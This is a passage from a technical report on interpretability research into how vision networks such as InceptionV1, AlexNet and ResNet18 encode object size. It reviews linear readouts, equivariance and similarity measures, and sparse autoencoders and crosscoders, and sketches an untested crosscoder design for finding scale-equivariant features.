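The researchers used photographs in which objects naturally appear at different sizes, because resizing an image leaves artefacts that channels may respond to. Annotators had drawn a bounding box around each object, which gave a scale ratio of

r = √(h_b w_b / (h_i w_i)),

where h_b and w_b are the height and width of the box, and h_i and w_i are those of the image. A box of 100 × 225 pixels in an image of 300 × 300 has a ratio of 0.5.

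Layer mixed8, deep in the network, has 1,280 channels. The researchers averaged each channel over all image positions, which left one number φᵢ per channel, and rescaled these numbers to a common mean and variance. They then looked for weights that predict the ratio:

r ≈ v₀ + v₁φ₁ + … + v₁₂₈₀φ₁₂₈₀.

They fitted the weights to 220 photographs of albatrosses and tested them on 220 others. With more weights than photographs, an ordinary fit can reproduce the training data exactly in many different ways. The researchers therefore also used Lasso, which minimises

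Σⱼ (rⱼ − r̂ⱼ)² + α Σᵢ |vᵢ|,

where r̂ⱼ is the predicted ratio for photograph j. The second term penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. A larger α leaves fewer channels in the readout.

With all 1,280 channels, the ordinary fit reached an R² of 0.87 on new albatross photographs. Lasso reached 0.84 with 40 channels (about 3%) and stayed above 0.6 with 13 (about 1%). The researchers also tested the albatross readout on kites (the birds) and racing cars. The table gives averages over ten random choices of photographs, and its R² for the ordinary albatross fit is slightly lower than 0.87.

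| Test photographs | R², all 1,280 channels | R², Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Albatrosses | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Kites | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Racing cars | 0.09 | 0.56 |

The ordinary fit seems to have relied on channels that specifically track the size of albatrosses, and Lasso removed many of them. The fitted direction varied more than its accuracy did. Two Lasso fits to albatross photographs gave directions 46° apart, and a fit to albatrosses and a fit to cars gave directions 77° apart. Unrelated directions in 1,280 dimensions would be about 90° apart. Size can therefore be estimated about equally well with many different sets of weights, so the Lasso result shows that 40 channels are enough to estimate size, but not how many channels carry it.

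### What a size readout measures

Andrearczyk and colleagues conclude that one channel is not enough to encode size, based on how the weights are spread over the channels and how accuracy falls as Lasso removes weights. But Lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps, which lowers accuracy when few remain. A more direct test would fit size to each channel separately and report the best score.

A good readout may need many channels even if the layer doesn't use superposition. Suppose each of 40 channels carries size plus independent noise with four times the variance of the size signal. One channel alone gives an R² of 0.2, but the average of all 40 gives 1/(1 + 4/40) = 0.91, and no features have to overlap. The readout's direction could also be one of 1,280 orthogonal directions that don't line up with the channels, as in the earlier rotation by 45°, which wouldn't require superposition either.

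A scale-equivariant family makes size readable. For the three circle detectors with responses (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), a weighted sum with weights (1/3, 2/3, 1) gives 1, 2 and 3, so the result rises by 1 each time the radius doubles. Size can also be readable without such a family, as the dark-area channel showed earlier.

The readout also reveals little about how the rest of the activation vector changes. Andrearczyk and colleagues model a change of size as a shift of the activations along the direction v. The circle family does not fit this model, since the first doubling changes its activations by (−3, 3, 0) and the second by (0, −3, 3). The readout still works because it measures only the component along its own direction.

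Averaging over positions is also a problem because large objects fill more of each map. If a channel gives 1 wherever there is an object of any size and 0 elsewhere, its average is the fraction of the image that the object covers, or about r². If the ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear function of r² predicts r with an R² of 15/16, or about 0.94. A channel with no size preference could therefore predict r better than the readout from InceptionV3.

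Andrearczyk and colleagues recognise this confound. They argue that if it were the only source of size information, a readout fitted to albatrosses would fail on cars, because different objects activate different neurons. The score of 0.56 for cars gives their argument some support. But a few channels might respond to almost any object, or to plain background, which shrinks as the object grows. The researchers considered reading the activations at the object's centre instead, but found this difficult because the centre can be in different parts of the bounding box. Using each channel's largest response instead of its average would also reduce the effect of area.

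They saw similar results in ResNet50, but caution that they studied only three classes and only linear readouts.

### Learning how activations change with size

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, estimated from data the single rule that equivariance requires. For a transformation g, they looked for a matrix M and a constant b such that

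f(gx) ≈ M f(x) + b

for every image x. They required the rule to be simple because a complicated one can exist for trivial reasons. If the activations preserve all the information in an image, one could reconstruct the image from them, transform it and run the network again.

The main test used AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers. The rule first moves each response to its expected position in the transformed image. Learned filters then mix the channels within a small neighbourhood, so each output channel can use every input channel. If a feature lies along a combination of fifty channels, the filters can use that combination without anyone having to identify the feature beforehand.

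Lenc and Vedaldi trained the filters to undo the transformation well enough for the later layers to classify the image correctly. They tested several transformations, including resizing by a factor of 1.41 in width, or 2 in area. AlexNet's top-1 error was 43% on unchanged images.

| Layer with the learned map | Error after resizing | Error after 90° rotation | Channels invariant to resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
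| None | 61% | 75% | – |
| Conv1 | 45% | 44% | 99% |
| Conv2 | 48% | 46% | 27% |
| Conv3 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| Conv4 | 49% | 49% | 98% |
| Conv5 | 50% | 53% | 98% |

Resizing added 18 percentage points of error, and a learned map removed 16 of them at Conv1 and 11 at Conv5. These error rates contradict the paper's statement, repeated by Andrearczyk and colleagues, that for scaling, a learned map is no better than leaving the features unchanged. The error rates do support the same statement about horizontal flips, where the error was 44% without a map and between 43% and 45% with one. Some of the improvement for resized images may have come from training the extra filters on those images, for example if the filters learned to compensate for blur.

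The last column of the table helps show how the learned map works. Lenc and Vedaldi replaced parts of the map with parts that only copy a channel to itself, possibly at a different strength, and counted how many channels they could treat this way before classification became more than 5% worse. In Conv4, they could do this for 378 of 384 channels, so the map in that layer mostly moves responses to new positions and barely needs to mix channels.

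A family of circle detectors in separate channels would require mixing between channels, because enlarging the circle moves the response from one channel to another. Conv2 is the best candidate for this, since only 69 of its 256 channels counted as invariant. But Lenc and Vedaldi did not trace which channels exchange responses when the size changes, and a channel could fail the invariance test for other reasons. Their change in size was smaller than the factor of two in Longon's tests, so a detector that tolerates moderate changes in size could count as invariant in their test.

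*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) lists other drawbacks of the method: it covers only affine rules (a matrix plus a constant), requires a separate optimisation and gives results that are not simple to interpret.

### Measures without a fitted map

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid the fitting step by specifying in advance how the output should change. They transform the image by a small amount t, undo the corresponding change in the output, and measure how fast the result varies with t:

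Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ(t)⁻¹ f(g_t x)] at t = 0.

Here g_t transforms the image and ρ(t) is the expected change in the output. For an equivariant function, their effects cancel, so the derivative is zero. The local equivariance error is the squared length of this derivative, averaged over images and divided by the number of outputs.

A class probability should not change with image size, so it can be compared across sizes without undoing any rescaling. If enlarging an image by 1% lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.80 to 0.79, the derivative with respect to relative size is about −0.01/0.01 = −1. For a whole layer, the squared length of the derivative vector sums the squared changes in all channels. Rotating the channel axes does not change this sum, so the measure does not depend on whether a feature lies along one channel or is spread across fifty.

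The measure depends on the expected change ρ. For a convolutional layer, Gruver and colleagues move the responses back to their original positions but leave the channels as they are. If enlarging a circle shifts the response from one channel to another, the shift counts as an error even if it follows a consistent rule.

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, demonstrate this problem using rotations. They tested networks designed to be exactly equivariant, and the local equivariance error did not detect the equivariance in any of them. A Sobel filter that measures the contrast between left and right is a simpler example. When the image turns by 180°, the filter's responses move and change sign. This change follows an exact rule, but a measure that accounts only for the movement gives a large error.

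Gruver and colleagues compared 410 classifiers, mainly on translation, rotation and shear. They included scaling in a separate analysis of ResNet50, where they used the chain rule to split the network's error into contributions from each layer. A layer's contribution is the error it introduces multiplied by how much later layers amplify or reduce it. Each layer's share of the error was almost the same for scaling as for translation. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to aliasing, which both downsampling and nonlinear functions such as ReLU can cause.

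That analysis locates the sources of error in ResNet50 but does not establish whether any layer has scale-equivariant features. It also covers only very small changes in size. A circle detector's response has a derivative of zero with respect to size at its preferred circle, even if the detector stops responding when the circle doubles in size.

Schlesinger and colleagues propose a measure that requires neither a fitted map nor an expected change. They run a set of images through the network and calculate the inner product between the activations of every pair. They repeat this for the transformed images and compare the two tables of inner products, K and K′, using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

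CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖).

Researchers first centre both tables, which amounts to subtracting the average activation. If the transformation rotates or reflects the activation vectors, all the inner products stay the same and CKA is 1. The researchers do not need to know which rotation or reflection it was.

A completely invariant layer also scores 1 because its activations do not change, so CKA cannot distinguish a scale-equivariant family from a set of scale-invariant features. Schlesinger and colleagues stress that a high score does not prove that the layer follows a particular rule.

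For images, they focus on 90° rotations, which lose no information. Resizing is less suitable. For example, if we apply the measure to the three circle detectors and double the radii, CKA is 0.89 because the largest circle no longer produces a response.

### When overlapping directions break a linear rule

A learned linear map can handle features along unusual directions, but it can fail when the directions overlap. Suppose three size features share two channels and lie along the earlier example's directions w₁, w₂ and w₃, which are 120° apart. The features respond to circles of radius 5, 10 and 20, respectively. Doubling the radius should turn w₁ into w₂, w₂ into w₃, and w₃ into zero, since the layer has no detector for a radius of 40.

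The three directions sum to zero. A matrix M that handles the first two circles correctly must therefore give

Mw₃ = −Mw₁ − Mw₂ = −w₂ − w₃ = w₁.

The map predicts the response to a small circle when there should be no response. The best fit to all three circles together accounts for only 83% of the squared length of the correct activations. Adding a constant lets the map fit all three exactly, but it then predicts a response to an image with no circle.

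If the layer had three channels and the features had three independent directions, a matrix could do all of this without error, even if the directions didn't line up with the channels. The matrix fails because the layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A nonlinear rule could still succeed, because the three circles and the blank image all produce different activations.

### Two networks with the same features

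Comparing separate networks raises the same issue, because two networks can represent the same features along different directions. Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first layers of one network to the later layers of AlexNet. Without conversion, the error was over 99%, because the channels of the two networks did not correspond. When both networks had been trained on the same images, a learned linear conversion reduced the error to between 43% and 50%, depending on the layer. Much of the information was interchangeable, although comparing channels with the same number would have shown almost nothing in common.

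A linear conversion works less well if the networks use superposition. Suppose two networks each store the same four features in two neurons:

- Network A has the activations f₁ − f₃ and f₂ − f₄.
- Network B has the activations f₁ − f₂ and f₃ − f₄.

Networks A and B represent the same four features but pair them differently. Each neuron stores two features with opposite signs, so if the features are rare, as in the earlier example, a ReLU readout recovers all four from either network with few errors. But if the features are independent and have equal variance, the best one-to-one matching of neurons gives a correlation of only 0.5, and using both of A's neurons to predict each of B's explains only half the variance.

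Longon and colleagues tested whether separating the features removes this kind of mismatch. They used a soft-matching score, which pairs the neurons of two networks to maximize their average correlation. For the toy networks described earlier, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each network and matched the autoencoders' latents (their learned units) instead of the neurons. The score rose sharply for networks with 16 or 32 neurons, and it approached 1 for the 32-neuron networks, which represented nearly all 64 features. It fell for the 8-neuron networks, perhaps because the two networks had few features in common.

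A sparse autoencoder has more units than the network it describes, and the extra units alone might raise the score. Longon and colleagues therefore tested autoencoders with random weights as a control. They found improvements in a vision transformer too, at both layers they examined, and the gain was larger in the deeper layer.

Linear regression gave less consistent results. One network's latents usually predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But latents usually predicted latents less accurately than neurons predicted neurons. Longon and colleagues attribute this partly to accumulated errors from two imperfect autoencoders. In a related test, they predicted brain activity recorded while people viewed photographs. Latents improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer in one representative person, with similar patterns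 in three others. These gains are consistent with superposition, but a richer set of inputs could also improve a regression for other reasons.

Liu and colleagues explain mathematically why whole-layer scores fall. If two networks store the same uncorrelated features with direction matrices W_a and W_b, CKA approaches

Tr(G_a G_b) / √(Tr(G_a²) Tr(G_b²)), where G = WᵀW.

G contains the overlaps between all pairs of feature directions. The score therefore compares the overlaps in the two networks, and the features themselves do not appear in the formula. For networks A and B above, the score is 4/8 = 0.5. Representational similarity analysis, a related method that neuroscientists often use, has the same limitation.

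The CKA score between two networks can be very low even when the features are recoverable. With 1,000 features of which 8 are active at once, a sparse readout becomes possible at a width of around 8 × ln(1000/8) ≈ 39 neurons, up to a constant factor. If the two networks use unrelated random directions, CKA at this width is about 0.04. In simulations with 1,000 features and 200 random pairs of networks at each width, the measured scores closely matched the predictions.

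Liu and colleagues then looked for the same effect in DINO and CLIP, two widely used families of vision models. In most of their 1,260 comparisons between layers, one model's latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. They take this as consistent with superposition. The result is hard to interpret, however, because they trained the autoencoders jointly on both models, partly to predict each model's activations from the other's. The autoencoders also had twice as many latents as there were neurons, and computed them with a nonlinear function. The latents could have outperformed a plain linear regression for these reasons alone. Longon and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by training their autoencoders separately.

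### Comparing In with Pre

The formula from Liu and colleagues also applies to a residual block if we treat In and Pre as the two networks. A whole-layer version of Longon's enlarging test would compare In's activations for each photograph with Pre's activations for an enlarged copy of the same photograph.

Suppose In has 512 features for small patterns in 128 channels, and Pre has an enlarged copy of each. If the two sets of features use unrelated random directions, CKA is about 0.2, as it is for two separate networks, and the best linear map from In to Pre explains about a quarter of the variance. Both scores are low even though every feature has a counterpart at the other size, so low scores don't rule out hidden scale-equivariant families.

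If the copies use the same directions, as they must for the sum to merge them directly, the two overlap matrices are identical and CKA is 1, however many features share the channels. CKA would also be 1 if Pre used a rotated version of In's directions, but then the sum would not merge the copies. One could distinguish these cases by using In's activations, without mixing channels, as a prediction of Pre's. The prediction would be accurate only if the directions matched. In a real block, CKA and the prediction's accuracy would both be lower, because In and Pre also carry features that have no copy at the other size, and because enlarging a photograph removes its border and softens its detail.

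## Sparse dictionaries that search for hidden features

Sparse dictionary learning tries to find the directions of features that nobody has thought to look for. It learns a list of candidate directions, called the dictionary, from the activations alone. A linear readout can't do this because a researcher has to choose in advance what to look for, such as object size. A similarity score needs no such choice, but it reduces a whole layer to one number. In InceptionV1, sparse dictionary learning has recovered curve detectors at angles where no neuron responded. This is the closest demonstrated case to a hidden scale-equivariant family, although the curves differ in angle rather than size.

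### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activation vector x at one image position and rewrites it as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The first step is the encoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc).

Each entry of z is a **latent**, and there are usually several latents per channel. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up one learned direction dᵢ per latent:

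x̂ = b_dec + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty. Bereska and colleagues explain that the penalty makes the latents compete, because activating one is worthwhile only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the added penalty.

The earlier example with two channels and three features shows why the penalty matters. At Post, feature A has the activation (0.71, 0.71) at both sizes, B has (1, 0) and C has (0, 1). A dictionary with only the directions of B and C reconstructs every image perfectly, since A is 0.71 of B plus 0.71 of C. Reconstruction error alone would therefore never reveal A. But describing A this way costs 1.41λ, while a third latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) describes it for λ. The penalty makes the larger dictionary better, and an encoder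 can compute its latents:

- z_A = ReLU(2.41h₁ + 2.41h₂ − 2.41)
- z_B = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)
- z_C = ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

Apart from rounding, each latent gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other two. The latent for A gives 1 at both sizes, so an SAE trained on this layer could find the scale-invariant feature that both channel tests missed.

The SAE has the same weakness as the earlier readout. If B and C appear together, the activation is (1, 1) and the encoder activates only the latent for A, at 2.41. If B and C often appeared together and A did not exist, a latent along (0.71, 0.71) would still reduce the penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ for each image containing both, so a latent is only a candidate for a feature.

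The penalty shrinks the latents. When one latent describes an activation of length 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. Training could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving a latent and doubling its decoder direction. One remedy is to weight each latent in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Another variant, the TopK SAE, has no penalty. It keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

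### Curve detectors between the neurons

In June 2024 Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers of InceptionV1, using two to eight latents per channel. Sparse methods suit curve detectors because, as *Curve Detectors* reports, the known curve neurons respond at only about 10% of image positions. The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, about five billion activation vectors counting repeats. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations.

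The main test used drawn curves, as the original study of curve neurons had. Gorton varied the angle and radius of the curves and measured each response in standard deviations. Some latents closely matched known curve neurons, while others responded to curves at angles between those the neurons covered. The layer had therefore carried a usable signal for those angles, spread over channels that nobody had labelled as detectors for them.

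Gorton checked the latents on photographs by dividing each latent's activation range into ten equal intervals and drawing random examples from each. This avoids judging a latent only by its strongest responses. In layer conv2d1, one latent detected brightness gradients throughout its range. Researchers had been unable to classify the channel that contributed most to this latent. The SAE separated that channel's responses into gradients at several angles, colour contrast and more complex line patterns.

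Channel 359 of mixed3b is one of the "double curve" detectors mentioned earlier. The SAE split it mainly into three latents, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell, while the maximum activations of the single-curve latents rose.

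A small calculation suggests why. Suppose a left curve activates channel 359 at 0.6 and a second channel at 0.8. Describing it with one latent along that direction incurs a penalty of λ, while using a double-curve latent for channel 359 and another latent for the second channel incurs 1.4λ. The double-curve latent can also help describe right curves, so training may keep it while λ is small, but giving each curve its own latent reduces the penalty more as λ grows. Two of the three latents rose, whereas general shrinkage would have lowered all three. The result is good evidence that this neuron mixes two features, but Gorton presents it as one striking example in "a very early report", not as a systematic finding.

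Gorton reports no experiment that removed the new detectors to see whether later layers use them. The study also did not compare the number of features with the number of channels, so it does not show that the layer has run out of dimensions. The drawn curves varied in radius, but Gorton used them to find missing angles and did not look for a family of detectors tuned to different radii.

### Features spread across branches

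An SAE can find only features in the channels it receives. Each later layer of InceptionV1 runs parallel branches with different filter sizes and concatenates their outputs. To save computing time, Gorton first trained SAEs on only the 3 × 3 branch of mixed3a and the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b, expecting each feature to use whichever filter size suited it best.

A later experiment contradicted this. Gorton trained an SAE on all the branches of mixed3b together and measured how much of each latent's direction lay in the 5 × 5 branch, counting positive weights only. Even the most specialised latent had only about 80% of its weight there, others had almost none, and many seemed to be spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the first experiment happened to study features that suited its method. Gorton concludes that SAEs trained on one branch will leave some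 features hidden.

This matters even more for features that differ in size, because a 5 × 5 filter covers a larger area than a 3 × 3 filter. If one layer contained small and large copies of a pattern, the copies might well lie in different branches, and an SAE trained on one branch would then miss some of them.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on whole layers from the start, using mixed4a to mixed4e, where polysemantic neurons are a more serious obstacle. The SAEs had 16 latents per channel, with 32 active at a time. Bozoukov chose TopK partly because ordinary SAEs can end up with many latents that never activate. In mixed4d, latents for animal parts typically had 40% to 60% of their weight in the 5 × 5 branch, so even "specialised" features used many channels outside it.

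Bozoukov also found that latents for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b feed a latent for animal faces in mixed4c. This resembles the merging of dog heads that Olah and colleagues found among single channels, and a network could merge sizes in the same way. But Bozoukov gives examples rather than a full survey, and none of them concerns size.

### One curved structure or many detectors

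Gorton's result could mean that InceptionV1 has more curve detectors than anyone had counted. But if the layer represents angle as one continuous loop, as Fel and colleagues argue, the extra detectors come from the SAE. The number of latents that cover the loop then depends on the dictionary size and the strength of the sparsity constraint.

Their alternative is a block-sparse featurizer, which activates directions in groups. They tested it on artificial data made by adding up points from known circles, spheres and other shapes, and measured how well a single group reconstructed each shape's contribution. The three versions of their method scored an R² between 0.93 and 0.97, while a standard SAE scored about 0.53. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, a post from Goodfire, the company where much of this research took place, is more favourable to SAEs. It explains that no single latent covers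 a whole curved structure, but several together can reconstruct it.

The block method also showed how the layer encodes the angle of curves in InceptionV1. Fel and colleagues split the group's response to a turning curve into components that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second component is the same for a curve and that curve turned by 180°, which may explain why some neurons respond alike to both. Random noise of the same strength would have contributed only about 0.04% to each of the higher components.

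These results cast doubt on attempts to count the missing detectors, but not on the main point of Gorton's test, that the layer responds to curves at angles where no neuron does. The same caution would apply to counting detectors for circle sizes, which would form an open arc rather than a loop.

### Curves in vision transformers

Sparse dictionaries have also found curve families outside convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained TopK SAEs on every layer of three vision transformers. In the second layer of one transformer, several latents each responded to curves at a particular angle, and together they covered all angles. A latent for arches in a later layer drew on a curve latent, which drew on line latents, much as curve detectors in InceptionV1 do.

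In the study's blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 non-specialists judged latents easier to interpret than neurons in every layer. The researchers also kept only the most important latents or neurons and measured how much of the network's response to the correct class remained. Averaged over different numbers of units kept, the standard transformer scored 94% with latents and 61% with neurons. This is better causal evidence than Gorton's study offers, although it concerns latents in general and not the curve family.

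Like ResNet18, a transformer adds each block's output to that block's input. Kim and colleagues found that strongly connected latents in neighbouring layers often had similar directions, which they interpret as evidence that the addition preserves features. An analyst may therefore sometimes be able to follow a feature through a residual network by its direction. This may not work for the large copy of a pattern, because a block has to compute that copy anew.

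### The group crosscoder

An ordinary SAE doesn't indicate which of its latents detect the same pattern at different angles, so someone has to sort them afterwards. Gorton (2024) built this sorting into the training in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*.

The method adapts the crosscoder, which researchers developed to find features shared by several layers. An ordinary crosscoder, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets it out, computes one set of latents from all the layers together:

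z = ReLU(Σ_ℓ W_ℓ h_ℓ + b),

where h_ℓ is the activation vector of layer ℓ. A separate decoder for each layer then reconstructs that layer from the shared latents.

Gorton replaced the list of layers with a list of transformed images. Let a(I) be the activation vector of one layer for image I, and let G be a set of transformations. The encoder receives only the activations for the untransformed image, but the decoder has to predict the activations for every transformed copy:

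x₀ = a(I), x = [a(gI) : g ∈ G],

f = ReLU(W_e x₀ + b_e), x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The loss, averaged over the training examples, is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖W_d,i‖,

where W_d,i is the decoder direction of latent i. This direction consists of one block per transformation, and each block has one entry per channel. Gorton used 16 rotations, 22.5° apart, with and without a mirror reflection, so each latent has 32 blocks. The layer was mixed3b.

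For a latent that detects arches, the first block contains the layer's typical response to an arch. The block for a 90° turn contains the layer's typical response to the same arch on its side, and the other blocks cover the remaining rotations. All the blocks must describe the same point in the scene, so Gorton rotated each activation grid back before sampling it. Gorton sampled only within a circular area, because the corners of a rotated picture fall outside the frame.

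To find related latents, Gorton compared their decoder directions after rearranging the blocks:

S_ij = max_g cos(W_d,i, g(W_d,j)).

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. A rotation shifts the blocks cyclically, separately for the plain and the mirrored copies. A reflection swaps the two sets and reverses the order of the blocks in each.

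For example, with four rotations and four curve channels, the latent for an arch has its response in channels 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive blocks, and the latent for the next curve has its response in channels 2, 3, 4 and 1. Compared block by block, the two latents have a similarity of 0, but shifting the second latent's blocks by one place raises it to 1. The calculation works equally well if each curve has a direction spread over fifty channels.

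Gorton used these similarities to plot the latents on a two-dimensional map, where they formed clusters that largely matched families already known from neurons. One cluster of divots and corners ran gradually from rounded to angular shapes. The latents of an ordinary SAE formed less distinct families. The similarity measure may explain part of that difference, because taking the maximum over all transformations groups rotated copies together by design. Gorton compared the ordinary latents without any transformation.

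A second analysis compared the blocks within a single latent. For a curve detector, two blocks matched only if they were a full turn apart. For a line detector, blocks half a turn apart also matched, because a line looks the same after a 180° turn. The group crosscoder had therefore learned each feature's symmetry without anyone specifying it.

The published evidence is these clusters and similarity maps. Gorton did not count the latents that lacked a matching neuron, so the study does not show how many hidden features the method finds. Many of the families in the study were already visible in single channels. The method also needs a lot of computing resources, since *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the dictionary grows in proportion to the number of transformations.

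Each decoder block records the layer's average response to a transformed pattern, whether or not that response comes from a matching feature. If enlarging a dot mainly excites a detector for blurred edges, the block for that size will contain the blurred-edge direction. A non-zero block therefore does not show that the layer detects the dot at the new size.

### What a scale version would need

Gorton mentions scaling as a possible extension, and Longon proposes adapting the method to features that ResNet18 adds together in its residual stream. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a version for scale. The design below is original to this report and untested. It must account for three differences between scaling and rotation.

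The first is that scalings do not form a circle. Suppose a layer has orthogonal directions d₅, d₁₀ and d₂₀ for circles with radii of 5, 10 and 20 pixels, and no response to other sizes. If the blocks show each pattern at half, equal and double size, the latents for the two smaller circles are

- radius 10: (d₅, d₁₀, d₂₀)
- radius 5: (0, d₅, d₁₀).

Moving the second latent's blocks one place to the left lines up d₅ and d₁₀ in both. But if the block that drops off the left end returns on the right, as it would for rotation, it puts 0 opposite d₂₀ and the similarity is only 0.82. The measure should therefore compare only the blocks that still overlap, which gives 1:

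S_ij = max_k cos over all sizes a for which both Wᵢ(a) and Wⱼ(a + k) exist.

Requiring an overlap of at least two blocks would help, because shorter vectors are more likely to match by chance. The typical cosine between random vectors with n entries is about 1/√n, or 0.06 for 256 entries and 0.04 for 512.

Resizing also changes what is in the picture. Enlarging an image to four times its width would leave only one sixteenth of it in the frame, and a crosscoder might learn the blur from enlargement rather than the pattern. One solution is to start from large photographs and only shrink them. From a photograph 896 pixels wide, one can cut windows of 896, 448 and 224 pixels around the same point, then blur the larger two and shrink them to 224 pixels. The pattern at the centre then appears at three sizes, each twice the last. A photograph 448 pixels wide would allow only two sizes.

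Centring each window on the sampled point also keeps that point in view. If the whole image were doubled in size instead, a point 10 cells from the centre of a 28 × 28 grid would move to 20 cells from the centre, outside the picture. Only the inner 14 × 14 cells, a quarter of the grid, would stay in view.

This procedure can't make the surroundings the same, because a neuron's receptive field takes in more of the scene at the smallest size than at the largest. The extra content varies between photographs, which makes the response less predictable and the blocks shorter. For example, if a latent's pattern produces a response of 1 in 60% of the enlarged pictures and 0 in the rest, the block that minimises the squared error has a length of about 0.6. Rotation has much less of this problem, because turning a picture loses little information. A scale version should therefore report the reconstruction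 error separately for each size.

The third difference is that rotated curve detectors share a layer, while small and large circle detectors in InceptionV1 are usually in different layers. Comparing the circle detectors' directions would be meaningless, because channel 17 of one layer has no special relation to channel 17 of the next. ResNet18 is a better place to look because a block adds each channel of In to the same channel of Pre, which makes directions in In and Pre directly comparable.

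### A crosscoder for one residual block

Block 2.1 is a natural place to start, since it had one of the two highest shares of passing channels in Longon's screen. In and Pre each have 128 channels. With three image sizes s, the target is

x = [In(sI), Pre(sI) : s = ½, 1, 2],

which contains 3 × 2 × 128 = 768 numbers. Here s = 1 is the middle size, so every pattern has both a smaller and a larger version to predict. The encoder receives In and Pre at the middle size only, a total of 256 numbers. If it received In alone, it would miss patterns that the block first detects at Pre. Post is not in the target, because the final ReLU would hide which of the two inputs had supplied the response.

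In and Pre should also not be rescaled separately. The block adds them as they are, so their strengths have to be compared in the same units.

The next table shows idealised block contents for a latent that detects the small copy of a pattern at the middle size, so the large copy appears when the picture doubles in size. In the table, v, u and w are unit vectors.

| What the block does | In, small | Pre, small | In, large | Pre, large |
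|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges two copies | v | 0 | 0 | v |
| Keeps two copies separate | u | 0 | 0 | w |
| Receives an invariant feature | v | 0 | v | 0 |
| Mixes dots with blurred edges | v | 0 | 0 | 0.1v |

In the first row, In + Pre equals v at both sizes, so the block creates a scale-invariant feature. The second row shows a scale-equivariant family that a later layer could merge. In the third row, In is already invariant and the block adds nothing. The last row is the false positive discussed earlier.

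The penalty would help the crosscoder find the first kind of feature. A single latent with the small copy at In and the large copy at Pre has a decoder direction of length √2, so its penalty is 1.41λ. Two separate latents, one for each copy, would have a total penalty of 2λ.

A short block, such as one of length 0.1, could mean either that Pre always responds weakly to the enlarged pattern or that it responds fully in a tenth of the pictures. Plotting Pre's individual responses along v would distinguish these cases.

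Whether a feature is hidden also depends on how many channels share it. If v has length 1, a suitable measure is 1/Σ_c v_c⁴, which equals 1 for a feature in a single channel and 25 for one spread evenly over 25 channels. The interesting latents would match the first two rows of the table, score high on this measure, and involve no channel that passes Longon's tests.

The crosscoder might still fail to learn such latents. *fmxcoders* (2026) compares two ways to measure whether a latent spans several layers. One uses the length of the latent's decoder direction at each layer. The other uses how much the latent changes when a layer is removed from the encoder's input. The two measures disagree, which the paper attributes to a structural failure of standard crosscoders to learn features that span layers. Long decoder blocks at both In and Pre would therefore be weak evidence by themselves that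 a latent spans both.

Running the encoder on the enlarged picture provides a further check. If latent i detects small circles and latent j seems to be its counterpart for large ones, then j should become active as i becomes inactive. This test doesn't use the decoder, so an accidental match between blocks would probably fail it.

### A simpler search at Post

An ordinary SAE could find some of the same features with less effort. Before developing the group crosscoder, Gorton tried recording how existing SAE latents respond to transformed copies of many images, but the paper reports no results. For scale, one could train an SAE on Post in block 2.1 and look for latents that respond about equally to a pattern at two sizes.

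Each such latent has a set of encoder weights e. Wherever the final ReLU clips nothing, the latent's input before its bias is

e · Post = e · In + e · Pre.

Suppose the two terms are 0.9 and 0.1 for the small pattern, and 0.1 and 0.9 for the large one. The total is 1 in both cases, so the block has built the invariance by adding two copies. If In supplied 0.9 at both sizes, an earlier block would have built the invariance.

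This search needs no new architecture, and Gorton and Lewis have already trained SAEs on ResNet18. It would miss copies that the block represents in separate directions, because no single latent would respond to both. Its success may also depend on the layer. In the ResNet50 experiments by Longon and colleagues, SAEs improved the match between two networks at the deeper layer but worsened it in the second stage. Block 2.1 is in the second stage, so block 3.1 may be a better place to start.

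## Tests with known answers and negative controls

A sparse autoencoder trained on a block of ResNet18 would return thousands of latents, and some would probably respond about equally to a pattern at two sizes even if the network had no scale-invariant features. Two kinds of experiment show how far to trust such a latent. In one, researchers put known features into artificial data and check whether a dictionary finds them. In the other, they train a dictionary on an untrained network, or stop the dictionary from learning, and check whether the results look any worse.

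### Planted features that rotate

Ege Erdogan and Ana Lucic planted features that rotate in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, which they published in November 2025 and later revised. They start from the usual assumption that activations are a sum of feature directions, and add a rule for transformed inputs:

f(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ(x) dᵢ, f(gx) = Σᵢ zᵢ(x) M_g dᵢ.

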